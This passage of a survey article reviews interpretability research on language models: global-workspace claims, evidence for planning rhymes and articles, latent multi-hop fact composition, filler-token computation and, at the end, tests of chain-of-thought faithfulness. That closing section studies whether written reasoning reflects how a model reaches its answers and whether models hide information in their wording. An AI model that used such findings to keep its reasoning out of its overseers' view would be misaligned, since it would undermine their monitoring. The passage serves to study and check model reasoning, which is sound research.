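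*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) contains three commentaries. In one, the consciousness researchers Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, and the researchers find the evidence for it strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that this stream also connects specialised modules, as the workspace does in global workspace theory.

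They are not yet convinced of the second claim. The lens selects directions because they influence what the model writes, so the wide effects of these directions are less surprising. Different concepts could have those effects through separate mechanisms. The lens may also miss any concept that has no single-token name, so counting active tokens may underestimate how much the model can hold at once. But they think the results "point strongly away" from the view that language models are stochastic parrots.

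That conclusion depends only on the weakest claim. A model that represents "spider" internally and uses that representation to find a number is combining intermediate results, whether or not those results share a single workspace. The evidence for structured computation is therefore stronger than the evidence for the analogy with the brain.

### Repeating the experiments on another model

The third commentary is by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and helped develop the linear Othello probes. He is convinced by the evidence that models store intermediate variables, but gives no strong opinion on whether they have a global workspace.

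Nanda considered another explanation for the two-step results, but a result from Claude counts against it. Under this explanation, a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might never identify France. It could combine a general "Frenchness" with the request for a capital and arrive at Paris in one step. Swapping France for another country would still work because it would also change the Frenchness, but swapping the capital should be about equally effective in the middle layers. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept worked better in those layers than swapping the answer.

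Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia got different results when they built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect on two-step questions, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, and that many of them linked closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The tests on arithmetic and poetry failed altogether, perhaps because of mistakes in the experiments or because Qwen is a weaker model. Tests with misspelled words and with questions in other languages worked.

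The replication therefore supports the lens as a way to find useful concepts, but it does not confirm the two-step and arithmetic results, which matter most for the question of reasoning. Nanda also warns that the lens's directions are approximate. An ablation may remove only part of a concept, and steering more strongly to compensate also increases the effect of the error in the direction.

This problem affects a new finding from the same replication. Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean", and these appeared in the lens when the model read ambiguous sentences, including puns and lines of verse. Steering against them made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun. When steered this way, it answered the joke "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with earnest praise for eggs as a breakfast. Ablating the same directions had little effect. The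 ablation may have only partly removed a routine Qwen uses to interpret unclear sentences, or the steering may have disrupted something else.

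## Whether models choose later words in advance

The "spider" experiments found a concept that Claude used but never wrote down. Researchers have also looked for words that a model represents several words before writing them. Such words would be evidence that a model looks further ahead than the next token, even though it outputs one token at a time.

Rhyming couplets are useful for testing whether a model plans ahead, because the end of the first line determines the sound that the second line must end with. If the first line ends in "light", the model might write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the last word, or it might represent a rhyme such as "night" before starting the line and choose the words in between to lead up to it. Both processes could produce the same couplet, so the text alone can't show which one the model used.

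### The carrot and the rabbit

Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had expected Claude to improvise, with separate paths for rhyme and for sense that met at the last word.

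When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Both edits changed the middle of the line as well as its last word. In the original line, the "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. In a sample of 25 other poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made Claude end the line with that word 70 percent of the time.

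The "green" result is hard to explain as improvisation, since nothing in the couplet called for that word and Claude still wrote a line that led to it. But the researchers inserted the word themselves, so the result doesn't show that Claude chooses words in advance on its own. The evidence for that comes from the suppression experiments and the graphs. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either their tools missed the features or Claude was improvising.

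### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this case into a definition with two conditions. Both concern a representation of some later word or concept:

- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to write that word later.
- *Backward planning*: the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

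A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. This would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because a model can predict the word in between, "is", without knowing the capital.

Under this definition, a probe that predicts a later word is not enough to show that a model plans. A model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has very predictable future tokens, but it doesn't need a plan to produce them.

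The simplest task that requires both conditions is choosing between "a" and "an". Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Here the model has to work out something about the token after next to predict the next one well, so training on next-token prediction can reward a model for looking ahead.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". All five models wrote "a" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it. The two smallest wrote "a" every time, so their accuracy on those cases is little evidence that they chose a later word in advance. Accuracy on the "an" cases was higher in the 4B and 8B models, but only the 14B model passed 80 percent.

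A second task was to continue passages such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model should write "is" because one dog remains. The small models tended to write "are" and then the correct number, giving "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but its result did not affect the verb.

### Testing the "accountant" features

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find features for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article. These planning features activated other features that raised the score of "an". When the correct article was "an", setting the planning features to zero lowered its probability in cases the models had got right, and multiplying them by five raised it sharply in cases they had got wrong, including in the 4B and 8B models. Neither edit had much effect when the correct article was "a". Since "a" is far more common, a model can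 probably write it by default, so only a correct "an" is good evidence of planning.

As a control, the researchers edited the same number of randomly chosen active features. Setting these features to zero occasionally did harm, but boosting them did not help. The improvement therefore depended on which features the researchers boosted.

The "accountant" features might have raised the score of "an" directly, as a side effect of how the model stores the two words. To check, the researchers repeated the edits while holding all the other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, so most of the influence seems to pass through intermediate features. A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word and so have nothing to plan. This explanation is less plausible for "is 1", and the edits worked on that task too.

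The 4B and 8B models had many planning features active when they correctly wrote "an" and far fewer when they didn't, so they seem to have had part of the planning mechanism but not to have used it reliably. A model that plans in one grammatical task does not necessarily plan in a similar one. In Spanish, where the choice of "el" or "la" depends on the gender of the noun that follows, even the larger models did poorly on "la", and the researchers found few planning features.

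### Couplets in Qwen-3

Rhymes test for planning over a longer distance than articles do, since a rhyme may be eight words away and an article comes just one word before its noun. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines and found that the 14B model completed about 60 percent of them with a proper rhyme. In the larger models, they traced a mechanism that looks more like improvisation than planning. Features that detect the approaching end of the second line make the model attend back to the end of the first, and information about the rhyme then moves into the second line.

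To test whether models plan ahead, researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line of a couplet and added those from another with a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is fairly good for models that often fail to rhyme at all.

If the model plans backward from the new rhyme, the words before it should make that rhyme easier to reach. The researchers took second lines written with and without the edit, removed the last word of each, and had the model fill it in while they again steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after both kinds of line. The edit had changed the middle of the line, but apparently not in a way that prepared for the rhyme.

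There were a few exceptions. In some couplets from the 14B model, a feature for "night" was active before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers boosted features like this during ordinary stories, the model sometimes adapted a whole phrase to fit the chosen word, as in "She saw a cat in the night". But even in the 14B model, only about 10 percent of the outputs contained the chosen word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it.

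### When a probe and a patch disagree

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared what models represent at the line break with what they use. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the hidden state at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote that word.

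On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. They did far better on couplets. In the largest model of each family, the line break was clearly more informative than the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. On their own, these results might suggest that large models in all three families plan their rhymes at the line break.

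Then they used activation patching on pairs of first lines, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". A patch succeeded if the model, given the line ending in "fright", wrote a second line that rhymed with "fear", such as "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often patching every layer at one position succeeded.

| Percent of lines with the other rhyme | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the line break |
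|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3 27B clearly used the rhyme information at the line break. Patching one layer at a time showed that this information moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. In the early layers, patching the last word changed the rhyme and patching the line break did not. This then reversed, and the effect at the line break peaked at 63 percent in layer 33.

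In the other models, the line break probably contains rhyme information because it attends to the word just before it. The probe detects this copy, but the model uses the original word when it needs a rhyme. This fits the mechanism that Hanna and Ameisen traced in Qwen-3. But a patch at the line break leaves the original word in place, so a model that used both sources and gave more weight to the word might also show no effect. The near-zero figures show that the model follows the word when the two conflict, which is slightly weaker than showing that it never uses the copy.

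Ma and Rui also found how the information reaches the line break in Gemma-3 27B. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's hidden state replaced, and saved the outputs of selected attention heads at the line break. They then inserted those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. Five heads in layers 28 and 30 were enough to change the rhyme 57 percent of the time, which is about 90 percent of the peak effect. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

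These percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the peak is 48 to 78 percent. Steering with a much larger set of lines gave the same pattern across the three largest models, so the contrast between them is better supported than the exact percentages.

Hanna and Ameisen report a similar disagreement outside poetry. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. On some models, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted fairly well which animal would appear. But when they replaced that token's hidden states at every layer with those from another prompt, the other prompt's animal appeared in less than 10 percent of cases.

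### Claims that planning is universal

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a much more positive conclusion from 23 open models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, that planning is universal from 1 billion weights upwards. To change a rhyme from, say, "-ing" to "-ight", they added one direction to the hidden state at a single token:

*s* = 1.5 × (average *h* for "-ight" lines − average *h* for "-ing" lines)

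Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In most models, it did so about as often as the model rhymed without steering. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which agrees well with the patching results.

An improvising model would also respond to steering at the last word, because it has to look up the sound it needs to match and the edit changes that sound. The result in all 23 models is therefore weak evidence of planning, and the case for planning depends on how steering affects the words in between.

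Maar and colleagues tested this by deleting the last word of a couplet and having the model complete the second line without seeing the first. "Soaring above where true joy will", for example, seems likely to end in "sing" even to someone who doesn't know the first line ended in "wing". All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. When the researchers steered the same couplet towards rhymes in "-ight", the second line became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steered lines led to their new rhymes about as reliably as unsteered lines led to theirs.

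This test is more sensitive than the one that found little backward planning in Qwen-3. In that test, the need to rhyme still influenced the model's choice of last word, so the words in between could affect it less. But subject matter could also explain some of this test's result. Lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about night or light, and the steering direction may encode some of that subject matter as well as the sound. A model steered toward the subject of light would write words that suit "light" without having chosen a rhyme.

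Steering a model toward a rhyme also doesn't show that it has picked a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light", which rhyme, they could change the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. These models may choose a sound early and the word later, whereas Claude seems to have represented "rabbit" itself.

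The question-answering results are better evidence of planning for a word. In all 23 models, steering at the end of a question towards a different answer, such as "heart" instead of "eye", also moved the article from "an" towards "a". Only Gemma3 27B was tested on the is/are task. In one problem, the correct answer was three keys, and steering towards "1" made the model write "is" 93 percent of the time and "1" 58 percent of the time. When "is" was written for the model without steering, it never answered "1", so the steering must have changed the number as well as the verb. Across problems with the answer 3, though, steering produced "is" an average of only 9.4 percent of the time, so a single problem may account for nearly all of the effect.

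### Smaller models and computer code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot line, and the model continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model seems to have improvised the rhyme rather than planned it.

They then examined 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. They counted a feature as planning if it pointed to a later token and if suppressing it early removed that token and changed both the next token and something in between. By this standard, the model planned in 13 tasks and improvised in 11, and the other 36 were unclear. In one task, the model had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which Python numbers as 1. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting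 rule. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma and the rule.

This is weaker evidence than the "green" experiment, because once the model has closed the bracket, "1" is unlikely to appear whatever caused the change. The evidence would be more convincing if researchers replaced the planned token with another and the model wrote a working program around the new one.

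In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) makes the most direct attempt to repeat the line-break result on small models, using four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Adding a feature for a word at the line break usually made that word the *first* word of the new line and left the rhyme unchanged. In another test, which did not depend on finding the right features, Jacopin copied the line break's entire hidden state, at every layer, from a poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the copied state. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the Claude result extends rather than a refutation of it.

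### How far the conclusions conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as planning. If planning only requires that the end of the first line control the rhyme, nearly every model that can rhyme will pass. Far fewer pass if the information has to move to the line break, but this requirement is strange by itself because a model could plan from the last word of the first line, and a model that stored a rhyme at the line break could still ignore it until the end of the next line. The patching results for Gemma-3 27B show forward planning but leave open whether the stored rhyme affects the words leading up to the rhyming word.

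Size only partly explains which models plan ahead, since Gemma2 9B uses the line break but the larger Gemma-3 12B and Llama 3.1 70B do not. The task also matters. Qwen-3 14B plans for "accountant" much more clearly than for a rhyme. There is strong evidence that some models represent a later word and use it to choose an earlier one, and in open models the best support comes from the a/an experiments. The evidence that models regularly do this across a whole line is much weaker, and the clearest example is still Claude 3.5 Haiku.

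Four families of models are a small sample, and outsiders cannot repeat the original experiment on Claude because its weights are not public. How a model is trained may also affect whether it plans. Hanna and Ameisen point out that in pretraining, a model that fails to predict "an" is given the correct "an" anyway before it has to predict "accountant", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from what it wrote, which could encourage more planning. These studies did not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, and their comparisons of models before and after instruction training gave mixed results. The instruction-trained Qwen-3 models were better at choosing "is" but slightly worse at choosing "an".

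## Combining facts without writing out the steps

Researchers can test whether a model works out one fact and uses it to find another without writing anything in between. For example, they can ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, and require the model to answer immediately. She was born in 1984, and the 1984 Games were in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. The middle term, 1984, is called the bridge entity, and it appears in neither the question nor the answer.

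Researchers often use the term "two-hop" for questions that require combining two facts, such as the earlier one about the legs of the animal that spins webs. A model with a general way to combine facts should answer these questions whenever it knows both facts, while a model that relies on lookup should fail unless someone has written down the combined fact.

### Ruling out shortcuts

A model could reach the correct answer by either of two shortcuts. It may connect Johansson with the United States because it has read many documents that mention both, without working out the year. Or it may guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

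Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to exclude both. They searched 4.8 billion documents from public training collections and kept a question only if no document mentioned both its subject and its answer. The Johansson question would fail this check. To catch guessing, they replaced the subject with a phrase like "the person" and dropped the question for any model that still got it right. They also dropped answers in which the model wrote the bridge entity first, and counted only questions for which the model knew each fact on its own.

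| Percent correct when the model knew both facts | All questions | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4 | 82.6 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 | 84.5 | 5.7 |

The overall scores mostly reflect the choice of questions, since 6,975 of the 7,232 had a year as the bridge and only 166 had a country. Without the safeguards, the average score was about three times as high. GPT-4o scored 92.8 percent when it could write out its reasoning.

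A general procedure for combining facts would not succeed for countries while failing for years. Yang and colleagues suspect that training text presents facts about countries together, or already combined, more often than facts about years.

The researchers could not see most models' training data, so their document search was only an approximation. They could check OLMo 7B directly, because this small open model's training text is public in the order the model read it. For 110 questions, OLMo knew both facts and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point in training, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the separate facts first. No passage it had read contained both the subject and the answer, so having seen the two together cannot explain these few successes.

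### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their attribution graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", which a stored link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced.

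Claude also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that the graphs show shortcut circuits like this alongside the real two-step ones. Many documents mention Dallas and Austin together, so when a model correctly names the capital of the state containing Dallas, the answer alone is weak evidence that it went through Texas.

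The steps do not always appear in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that combine up to four facts. The researchers inserted hidden states into a separate prompt and checked which names the model wrote. On two-fact questions, the bridge entity became readable in earlier layers than the answer. On four-fact questions that Llama 3 8B got right, the final answer became readable at the end of the question in layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's name, in layer 5.6 on average.

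Liu and colleagues suggest that models recall many related facts in early layers and select among them in later ones. This result is hard to interpret for questions about real facts, because a shortcut from the subject to the answer would also make the answer appear early. It is still evidence against assuming that models reach every correct answer by resolving the facts one after another.

### Teaching models invented facts

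Researchers can be sure that no document links the two ends of a chain if they make up the facts. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as Russ being married to Hay and Hay being born in a city called Showing. For 450 of these chains, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn the task. For another 243, the training data included only the separate facts, and the researchers then asked the models combined questions, such as where Russ's spouse was born.

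The models learned the separate facts. They did well on new questions that combined those facts when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Llama may have failed because a transformer goes through its layers in a fixed order. If it stored the fact about Hay in an earlier layer than the fact about Russ, it would retrieve Hay's name too late to look up the city. Balesni and colleagues therefore trained the marriages into the early layers and the birthplaces into later ones. Llama still failed, and it also failed when they added a training penalty that pushed its hidden states to represent the bridge entity.

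Llama did much better when only the first fact was invented. In one case, it learned that the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, a fictional person, was Scala, and had to name the language's creator, Martin Odersky. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama recalled more than 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones, and correctly answered about 20 percent of the questions that required combining the two. This is strong evidence that it can combine facts internally, since nobody had written about Nadia before. But a model that always combined the facts it could recall would have scored around 65 percent.

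Models also beat chance when two invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The training result is weaker evidence than the prompt result, because a document that mentions Russ and then Showing can teach a model to link them directly.

### Why the second fact matters

Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model represents "Hay" in one form when it is about to produce the name and in another when it has just read it. The result of the first lookup would then be in the wrong form to start the second. They could not explain why the model still got from Nadia to Odersky despite this problem.

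*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on small transformers trained from scratch on made-up facts. The training data included every fact separately and 95 percent of them in two-step combinations as well. The models learned to answer new combinations even when the first fact had only appeared separately, but they failed whenever the second fact had.

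In their account, a model that learns a fact separately looks it up in its lower layers, starting from the written name. The upper layers only learn to turn the result into output. In a two-step question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They have never learned to do this for facts that only appeared separately.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by building models that run the same layers twice, so the second pass can reuse the lookups learned in the first. On facts from Wikidata, a public database, a GPT-style model of this type correctly answered 79 percent of questions whose second fact had appeared only on its own in training, and 66 percent when both facts had. In the main experiment, an ordinary model stayed near chance on both kinds of question.

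This account fits the results with invented facts fairly well. Text about programming often refers to a language without naming it, so Llama may have learned to combine facts about Scala with other facts, but its training never required this for Hay's birthplace. The account may also explain why training the birthplaces into later layers did not help, since those layers still learned them from the written name. Writing out the bridge entity avoids the problem because the name goes back into the first layer as an ordinary token.

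In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered 97 percent of questions about single facts. They correctly answered only about 1 percent of questions that required combining facts, such as when someone's friend was born, if they had seen that person's facts only separately. The researchers tried nine ways of adding combined facts about *other* people to the training data, but none raised this figure above 2 percent.

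For people who did appear in the added text, accuracy reached 76 percent. Much of that accuracy could come from recall, because many of the added statements gave the combined fact directly. Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about something only if its training text already included combined facts about that thing. They argue that larger models would have the same limit, but the largest model they tested had 774 million weights.

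### Tokens with no content

Researchers can give a model more computation without letting it write out any steps by placing filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. The model computes hidden states for the filler as it does for any other text, and it can use those states through attention when it processes later tokens. According to a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, filler should therefore not help if it comes before the question, because attention gives each token access only to itself and earlier tokens.

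Filler tokens such as dots let a model do more computation in each layer, but they don't add layers. A model can use a result it has written down in its later computation, but it can't use one that it reached only in the last layer above a dot if the next token is another dot.

In early tests, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023) found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better with filler than without it. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) then showed that transformers can learn to use filler, and that on certain tasks it can work as well as a chain of thought. But the small models in that study needed special training on problems whose parts can be solved in parallel.

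More recent models benefit from filler without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reports that adding a sequence of counting numbers as filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45 to 51 percent, with no written reasoning allowed. One reader wondered whether the filler helped only because the model took it as a sign that the question deserved care. The score stayed between 50 and 51 percent when Greenblatt removed the text explaining the filler, and when he called the numbers distractors in another version.

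### Longer chains of real facts

In January 2026 Greenblatt used filler in a test whose questions chain two to four facts. One question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. A three-step question asks for the flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the Union equals the age at which Pushkin died. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

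The steps in these questions are mostly unrelated, so few documents are likely to connect the start of a question to its answer. Each type of question has many possible answers, and always giving the most common one would score below 5 percent. Greenblatt also left out descriptions that work almost like names, such as "the 17th US president". Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7 percent of the separate facts right, so missing facts explain very few of its failures.

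| Percent correct | Two steps | Two steps, with filler | Three steps | Three steps, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

GPT-4, from 2023, answered only 9.7 percent of two-step questions correctly and 3.9 percent of three-step questions, and it could have reached the second figure by guessing. Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions. Newer models did not always do better, since Opus 4 beat the later Opus 4.5. The leading models have changed since January 2026, so these figures may understate what current models can do.

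Gemini 3 Pro may have reasoned before some of its answers, because users cannot turn its reasoning off. Greenblatt tried to prevent this by writing the beginning of its reply, and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. But the service that passed on the responses might sometimes have left the reasoning out. Greenblatt put the chance that this had greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10 percent. If hidden reasoning had been common, Gemini should also have done well on four-step questions, and it did not.

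Much of the difficulty comes from having to do the steps in order. In 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. One of Gao's test questions asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got it right all 128 times. On a larger set of such sums, they scored 86 and 89 percent, respectively. A model can look up the two numbers in a sum at the same time, but it needs the sum before it can find the element with that atomic number. When the questions added this step, the scores fell to 7 and 36 percent.

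### What models compute at the filler positions

Greenblatt could not look inside Claude or Gemini. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on tasks with known intermediate values:

| Percent correct | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek V3, with filler | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter of a state's capital, or a similar question | 61 | 70 | 69 | 75 |
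| Sum of two facts | 21 | 24 | 27 | 36 |
| Chain of equations given in the question | 31 | 61 | 18 | 36 |

With filler, DeepSeek's accuracy at adding a fact to a given number, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, rose from 54 to 72 percent. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler on this task, while scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help. Qwen 3 480B, also a large model, improved only slightly on the letter questions and did not improve on addition.

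Brauer and colleagues then used the logit lens to read the hidden states at the filler positions. Suppose DeepSeek has to add the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). When it answered such questions correctly, the first number tended to appear at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum (here 80) appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek answered incorrectly, the two numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

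To test whether the model uses the information the lens shows, the researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. In one question, they replaced only the states that later tokens could read from the dots, using the corresponding states from the other question. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13 percent of the time.

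Damage alone would not make that particular number more likely. The original question was still in the prompt, where the model could read it directly, which may partly explain why complete swaps were rare. Another control used the sums of two facts. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93 percent of the effect of transplanting all the filler. Transplanting the other 41 positions had little effect and never changed the model's answer to that of the other question.

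On the chain of equations, transplants changed the answer 35 percent of the time but produced the other question's answer only 6 percent of the time, so most of the changed answers were wrong for both questions.

The filler does not seem to work like a hidden chain of thought. When DeepSeek answered the equations with filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as without it, but spread over more positions. When DeepSeek wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. We would expect this difference if filler gives the model more positions to compute in but no more layers, though Brauer and colleagues compared the patterns by eye and on only one task.

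### When the facts are in the prompt

Combining facts given in the prompt should be easier for a model than combining facts it has to recall from training. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this on new models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, trained on one or two trillion tokens. The prompt gives the birth years of three people and says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of the first three. If Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model has to complete "Bob was born in the year of" with 1987. Guessing among the three years is correct 33.3 percent of the time.

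When the prompt stated a person's year directly, models trained on a trillion tokens gave the correct year at least 99 percent of the time. On the two-step version, nearly all of them scored within five percentage points of chance. Only the 8-billion-weight transformers did better, scoring about 50 percent, and they lost most of that advantage when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the prompt. A model would score 50 percent if it solved a quarter of the questions and guessed on the rest, or if it could only rule out one of the three years on each question and guessed between the other two.

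Allen-Zhu's models had only been pretrained, and on much less text than commercial models of the same size. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was trained on about 15 times as many tokens. Llama 3 8B, a close relative that had also been trained on instructions, did better than chance when Balesni and colleagues put invented facts in the prompt. When Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of the facts it needed and repeated the tables and the question, it correctly answered all the two- and three-step questions and more than 75 percent of the four-step ones, still without written reasoning. Allen-Zhu's models therefore seem to be at an early stage of acquiring a skill that larger or longer-trained models have, although these comparisons do not separate the effects of size, data and later training.

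More training has helped less when a model has to remember the facts. Scores range from 1 percent to 85 percent, largely because the experiments used different facts. They are high for countries, which training text often combines with other facts, and lowest for invented second facts that a model has only seen separately. Where researchers have excluded the shortcuts, models cannot have succeeded by looking up a stored answer. The failures show that the ability is not general, because a general procedure would work on any two facts the model knows.

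Every model scored near chance on Greenblatt's four-step questions when it couldn't write out its reasoning. Opus 4.5 answered more than 95 percent of them correctly when it could, so the failures without written reasoning don't come from not knowing how the facts fit together.

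## Whether written reasoning produces the answer

Writing out the steps made a great difference to Claude Opus 4.5 on four-step questions, but that result does not explain how the writing helped. Three questions need separate answers:

1. Does writing a chain of thought raise accuracy?
2. Does the answer depend on the content of the chain of thought?
3. Does the chain of thought describe the process that produced the answer?

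Any extra text gives a model more computation, so written reasoning could raise accuracy even if its content made no difference. The reasoning could also affect the answer but leave out something else that influenced it. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer, and post-hoc if the model had settled on the answer before writing the reasoning.

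### Cutting and corrupting the text

Many later experiments build on four tests from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave eight multiple-choice tests to an Anthropic model with 175 billion weights. In one question, 30 percent of a population own a television, 24 percent of those owners have at least four, and the model has to work out what share of the whole population has at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2 percent. The researchers changed chains of thought like this one in four ways:

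- They cut the text off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately.
- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, and let the first model continue from there. When 24 percent became 20 percent, the model calculated 6 percent. That was not an option, so it chose 4.67 percent.
- They had the model reword the beginning of the text without seeing the question.
- They replaced the whole text with filler dots.

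The first two tests measure how often the answer changes. The table gives results for four of the eight tests, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut or corrupted the text.

| | Accuracy without written reasoning | Accuracy with it | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
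| Completing a passage (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On the logic questions, writing out its reasoning barely raised the model's accuracy, but its answers still depended on what it wrote. On HellaSwag, writing out its reasoning made the model less accurate, so some of that dependence must have been harmful. A gain in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much a model uses what it writes.

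Rewording the written reasoning hardly affected accuracy, which is evidence that the model did not hide useful information in its choice of words. The dots did not help this model, although they help some later ones.

Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight tests, writing out reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of a model with 175 billion. On addition problems, models depended less on the written reasoning when they were larger or the sums were easier. This is probably because a model that can already solve a problem has little need of written steps. Post-hoc reasoning on an easy question is therefore weak evidence about what the same model does on a hard one.

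### Feeding partial reasoning back to the model

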